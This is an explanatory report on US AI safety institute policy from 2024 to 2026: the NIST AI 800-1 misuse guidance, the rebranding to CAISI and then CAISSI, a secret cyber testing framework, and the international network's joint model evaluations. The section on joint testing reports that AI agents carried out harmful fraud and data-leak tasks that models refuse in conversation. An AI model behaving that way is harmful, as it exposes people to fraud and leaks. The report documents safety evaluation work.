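AISI's main guidance was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or NIST AI 800-1, which it released as a draft on 26 July 2024. It covered the deliberate use of a model to do harm, for example to develop weapons, attack computer systems or make sexual images of children. It did not cover accidents or bias.

Under the draft's seven objectives, developers should anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, make sure it was under control before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell the public what they were doing. The draft filled in some of what the strategic vision had left vague. A developer was to decide in advance how much risk it would accept and hold back any model that exceeded that limit. But each developer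 would set its own limit, so two companies could both follow the guideline and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

AISI received more than 70 responses. One difficulty was that the draft addressed only the company that first develops a model, although cloud providers, app makers and others also influence how people use it. Open models were another difficulty. Their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download, and cannot then withdraw the model or watch how strangers use it, so advice written for a company running its own service is hard for them to follow.

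The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. AISI added advice for other companies in the supply chain, more material on open models, and appendices on evaluating models and on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. It also put more weight on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing models, books and search engines. This approach sensibly avoids counting textbook information as a new danger, but it can become too permissive, because each new model may add only a little risk beyond the one before it while the total danger grows.

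AISI asked for comments by 15 March 2025, but NIST lists no final version among the centre's publications up to December 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a later draft with a similar number, but that is a separate document about how to run and report tests that a computer can score.

### From AISI to CAISI

In February 2025 it looked as if the institute might not survive. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, relayed reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, targeting those on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal jobs. Most of AISI's staff were on probation because the office was new, so a cut meant to save money across NIST could have removed most of them. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy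 group, said the savings would be "trivial" and the harm to national security immense.

At his confirmation hearing, the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, praised NIST's AI expertise and said he wanted light-touch standards. He kept the institute but changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to regulate.

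Much of AISI's work continued under its new name, CAISI. Burkhardt told NIST's advisers in *NIST Announcements* (2025) that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. Biden had given AISI nearly the same role eight months earlier. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

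The new mission left out individual rights and added rivalry with other countries. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office also assesses foreign systems for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and opposes foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American companies. In March 2026 slides, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for CAISI, including spreading American AI, protecting it from adversaries and tracking competition with China. The list also included secure deployment but did not use the word "safety".

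CAISI's reports followed these priorities. In 2025 CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and then two models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. NIST's summaries of the centre's work from those two years name only Chinese models. CAISI needs no agreement with the developer to test a model that anyone can download, and it can publish results on Chinese models without upsetting an American company whose cooperation it needs.

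CAISI also produced reports on methods, in keeping with AISI's approach. NIST AI 800-3 argued that testers should state the statistical model behind their results, which is useful when one puzzle out of 40 can change a ranking. NIST AI 800-4 covered the monitoring of AI systems after release. CAISI separately agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase.

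Access to American models grew. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provided for evaluations before deployment. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the administration's directives, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Five large developers now had agreements, up from two in 2024. One of the new ones, Elon Musk's xAI, had stayed out of AISI's Consortium.

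### The unpublished framework of 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave national security agencies the lead in testing models for cyber risks. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, the agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities. Any model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

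The 2024 strategic vision set no threshold at which a test result would count as alarming. The government was now to have one, at least for cyber attacks, but outsiders could not see it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objected that no outsider would be able to catch errors. It proposed that federally funded research centres check the work and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

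Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train a model to do well on them and attackers could learn from them. The reason for keeping the procedure itself secret is less clear. The administration finished a voluntary framework for the testing by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. More than a month later, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

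The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in September, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI critic Marcus (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government later refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group.

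This reduced NIST's influence more than its formal responsibilities. Biden had already assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA, and the centre's mission covers "unclassified evaluations". But a company could now have its main contact at NIST while the NSA made the most important decision about its next model.

### CAISSI in November 2026

By October 2026 the centre had its third name, CAISSI, in which the final "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The name therefore does not mean that the office had started studying machines far cleverer than people.

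On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in the article carried by ABC News, that the centre still had no permanent leader. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked for it to get more of both.

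The reporting arrangement is difficult to assess because it was informal and both sources had left the government. CAISI was never legally independent, because it belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president. The main protection for its findings was NIST's habit of publishing them.

The Associated Press's report that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The centre published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues noted, and in October it joined the NSA and other agencies in issuing advice on preparing for incidents involving AI. However, members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and it did not regularly publish what it found in the unreleased American models it had access to.

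The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI". In September Trump had also asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but he did not explain how the government would check that they complied.

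Sixteen days after the article appeared, CAISSI released another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). Uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model. Testers can measure it with A/B comparisons, which AISI had listed among its methods in May 2024. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

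## What did governments agree at Seoul about a network of safety institutes, and what came of it?

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed that they wanted to develop an international network of AI safety institutes, but they took on no binding duties. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) first met in San Francisco that November, with AISI as its chair. It was still operating in 2026, but its name no longer included "safety" and the UK had taken over its coordination.

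### Agreements before Seoul

AISI's closest foreign partner was the UK institute. On 1 April 2024, Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what governments intend to do but usually has no legal force. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods and infrastructure. They also planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on technical research and possibly exchange staff. They would share information about all their activities, as far as national laws and their contracts allowed.

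The exception for contracts was important because both institutes needed companies' consent to test unreleased models, and a company could require one institute not to share everything with the other. Testing a publicly available model avoided this problem.

The two governments also promised to seek similar partnerships with other countries, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. That same month, the US and the EU announced at a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council that AISI and the EU AI Office would jointly develop tools for evaluating models, as Courtney Lang wrote for the Atlantic Council (2024). The AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, so it had regulatory powers that AISI lacked.

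By the time of the Seoul summit, the U.S. Department of Commerce was also listing collaborations with Japan, Canada and Singapore. Some of this work was modest. For Japan and Singapore, NIST had produced "crosswalks", which match its AI Risk Management Framework to each country's guidance. According to NIST's minutes, Kelly added Kenya to the list in June but described the link with the EU only as a dialogue.

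### Three descriptions of one agreement

The British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May as a successor to the one at Bletchley Park. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired an online meeting of national leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The leaders adopted a broad declaration on cooperation, and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, contained the plan for a network of safety institutes.

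Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The signatories expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They listed steps they "may" take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. They set no date or budget, and did not say who could join or how members would make decisions.

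The British government made this sound firmer in its press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. It said that the agreement had "committed" nations to work together to launch a network. The signatories had written that their cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, but the British government wrote that it "will include" this.

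Raimondo was more careful about what other countries had agreed and more specific about US plans. She announced that the US would "help launch" a network and that AISI would bring the institutes together near San Francisco later that year, which was the only next step named in any of the three texts.

The British and US governments both claimed credit. Donelan said that other nations had followed Britain's "call to arms" by founding institutes. In September, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) described the Network as something Raimondo had launched at Seoul. The idea was older than either account suggests. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) pointed out that governments at Bletchley had already resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. China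 signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul Statement. The US has the better claim to having turned the idea into an organisation, since it called and chaired the first meeting.

### Why share methods?

AISI's strategic vision had made international coordination part of its third goal, and there were good technical reasons for this. Lang noted that experts disagreed on the difference between a "frontier", an "advanced" and a "general purpose" model, and on what counted as red-teaming.

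CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, also argued that if ten jurisdictions each wanted proof of safety by a different measure, companies would face heavy costs and trade would suffer. With a common measure, governments could still choose different levels of acceptable risk, as they do for cars and aircraft. Microsoft helped pay for the report, and large exporters of AI would gain from this arrangement, but so would a small institute that could reuse another country's tests. Kelly told NIST's advisers in June that AISI should build on Singapore's work on authenticating content and Canada's work on reducing risks, rather than duplicate it.

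CSIS also thought the network would serve US interests. The EU AI Office had to develop codes of practice for the most capable models, almost all of which came from US companies. Being in a network with the office would let the US argue for its preferred methods before the EU settled on others.

Deciding which countries to include was harder. NIST's advisers discussed with Kelly whether to share information only with close allies or with a broader group of countries, and how to include Africa and Asia. They also discussed the strategic importance of not isolating countries, since isolation could lead to separate regional standards. The minutes do not record her answers.

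Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested that how widely institutes should share information depended on the kind of information. Institutes could safely tell almost anyone how they were set up, what software they used and what they counted as an AI incident. Techniques for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model were more sensitive, and institutes might share those only with countries that already exchanged intelligence. Test results fell in between. Sharing them would save work and help institutes without access to unreleased models, but companies might be less willing to cooperate if they knew that ten governments would see the results.

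### The San Francisco meeting

The Network met on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya had not signed at Seoul. Germany and Italy had, but they took part only through the EU. Some members did not yet have an institute, and CSIS noted that autumn that Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would create one.

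In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members chose four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would dispute these criteria, and the members still had to work out how to apply them.

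The money announced at the meeting was for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fraud and sexual images of children. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* put the total at more than $11 million and itemised it:

| Source | Pledge (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
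| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The total is right if it counts only one year of the Korean and Australian money. More than a third of the total came from private sources, and the American contribution also covered broader work on responsible AI in developing countries. None of the pledges paid for a secretariat or gave the Network its own budget.

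The US kept its most sensitive work within its own government. Alongside the meeting, it set up a taskforce under AISI to test models for risks involving weapons, cyber attacks and critical infrastructure. The taskforce's members came from US agencies such as the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the NSA.

Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, and TIME reported that the effect on AISI was unclear.

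### Three joint tests

AISI and the UK and Singapore institutes ran the Network's first joint exercise in October and November 2024, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. The exercise also fulfilled the American and British plan to jointly test a publicly accessible model.

The institutes used easy, well-known benchmarks because they wanted to compare their methods, not to learn anything new about Llama. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent, well below the American result. The teams compared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. Once they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 for the US and 94.8 for the UK, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from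 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The next difference, in how the institutes prompted the model, was not a mistake. The institutes gave Llama reading questions, some of which had no answer in the text, to see whether it would make one up. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. These results were the best evidence the Network produced for its own usefulness, because if a government had set its limit for a dangerous ability at 80, the same model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

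Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, published in February 2025. The members translated questions into ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, to see whether two open models would respond as safely as they did in English. A language model graded the answers and human speakers checked its grades. The automatic scores looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially those with less training data. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) acknowledges that the members ran each question only once per language and had few reviewers for some languages. The members also ran cyber tests, and saved time by agreeing on their prompts beforehand, which they had not done in November.

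The American role was already shrinking. The Singapore institute credits the US with input and analysis on the cyber tests, but the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the US among the participants. Every founding member except the US took part in the third exercise, published in July 2025.

That exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. According to the UK institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the better of the two models behaved safely in about 57 per cent of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35 per cent. The rate reached 60 to 70 per cent for the most favourable combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99 per cent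 in the earlier tests of conversation. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still carry it out as an agent.

The automatic graders also did badly, disagreeing with human reviewers about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. In the cyber tests, which the UK led, technical faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so a careless tester could have mistaken some of those failures for a lack of ability.

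The members did not name the models in the third exercise. This was reasonable for a study of methods, but it meant nobody outside the network could use the results to choose a safer product.

### The Network after 2024

AISI did not remain chair of the network. According to slides by the Korean AI Safety Institute, after the change of government in the US, the chair was undecided from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 until July. During the same period the UK institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and AISI became CAISI.

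In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same. MLex headlined its report *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The new name described what the members had been doing, since all three exercises were mainly about measurement. It probably also made it easier for the US to stay, because the US office had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier.

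CSIS had recommended that the US lead the Network, but added that members should earn leadership through their contributions. By that standard the UK was the natural choice. The British institute had helped lead all three joint exercises, and CSIS put its budget at about £50 million a year, when most members had around $10 million.

The members then tried to turn their experience into common rules. In February 2026 the UK institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that they agreed evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. The members had not agreed on how much to publish about methods that could help people reproduce dangerous abilities, a question similar to the one NIST's advisers had raised in June 2024.

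The network's members completed their first guidance document in July 2026, when they met in Seoul again. It advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping records, according to the UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance came 26 months after the Statement of Intent, which is slow compared with how fast the models develop. It built on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated benchmark tests, so the US still had some influence over the methods even though it no longer led the group. At the same time, the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published a paper on one of the open questions. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as data on weapons and successful jailbreaks.

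Governments also continued to make bilateral agreements. In October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed theirs, planning to share information on frontier risks, coordinate evaluations and explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The 2024 memorandum between the US and the UK covered much the same activities.

### Disputes over membership and purpose

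China's absence drew the most criticism. Chinese representatives had attended the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI had signed the companies' safety commitments. DigiChina reported several theories for the absence. The Chinese government may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of not being invited. Raimondo had said in May that she wanted "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI, which supports the second theory.

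In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing research bodies that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the safety institutes. China then had an organization that could represent it in the network, but the country was still not a member in July 2026.

The argument for keeping China out is that members might reveal how to find dangerous abilities in a model, or how American systems work. This is a good reason not to share everything, but the first two exercises used models that anyone could download and mostly public benchmarks, so a Chinese team would have learned few secrets from them. Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise in which Chinese researchers or universities could join as associates or observers without a vote. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco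 sessions.

Poorer countries were also largely missing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) noted that a process led by the United Nations would include more of them, and that China preferred this route. CSIS replied in effect that a small group of experts could work faster, and suggested that new members should first show they had something to contribute. A strict test of this kind might have excluded Kenya, which had no institute in 2024. Yet Kenya supplied tasks, tools, translations and human reviewers for the exercise on agents, so a narrow idea of expertise would have been a mistake.

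Others asked whether the world needed another body working on AI standards. The Network has no mandate to set global standards, and a second article from the Atlantic Council recommended that it advise the organisations that do. Adan and colleagues thought the institutes could reach agreement on technical questions faster than those organisations. The first guidance took 26 months, which gives their argument little support, although the joint tests uncovered practical problems that a committee drafting a standard might easily have missed.

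Institutes also need access to models, which better methods do not provide. At the San Francisco meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said testing of advanced systems should be mandatory but governments needed to be careful about how they did it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that two years later even the UK institute, the best funded of the group, had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.
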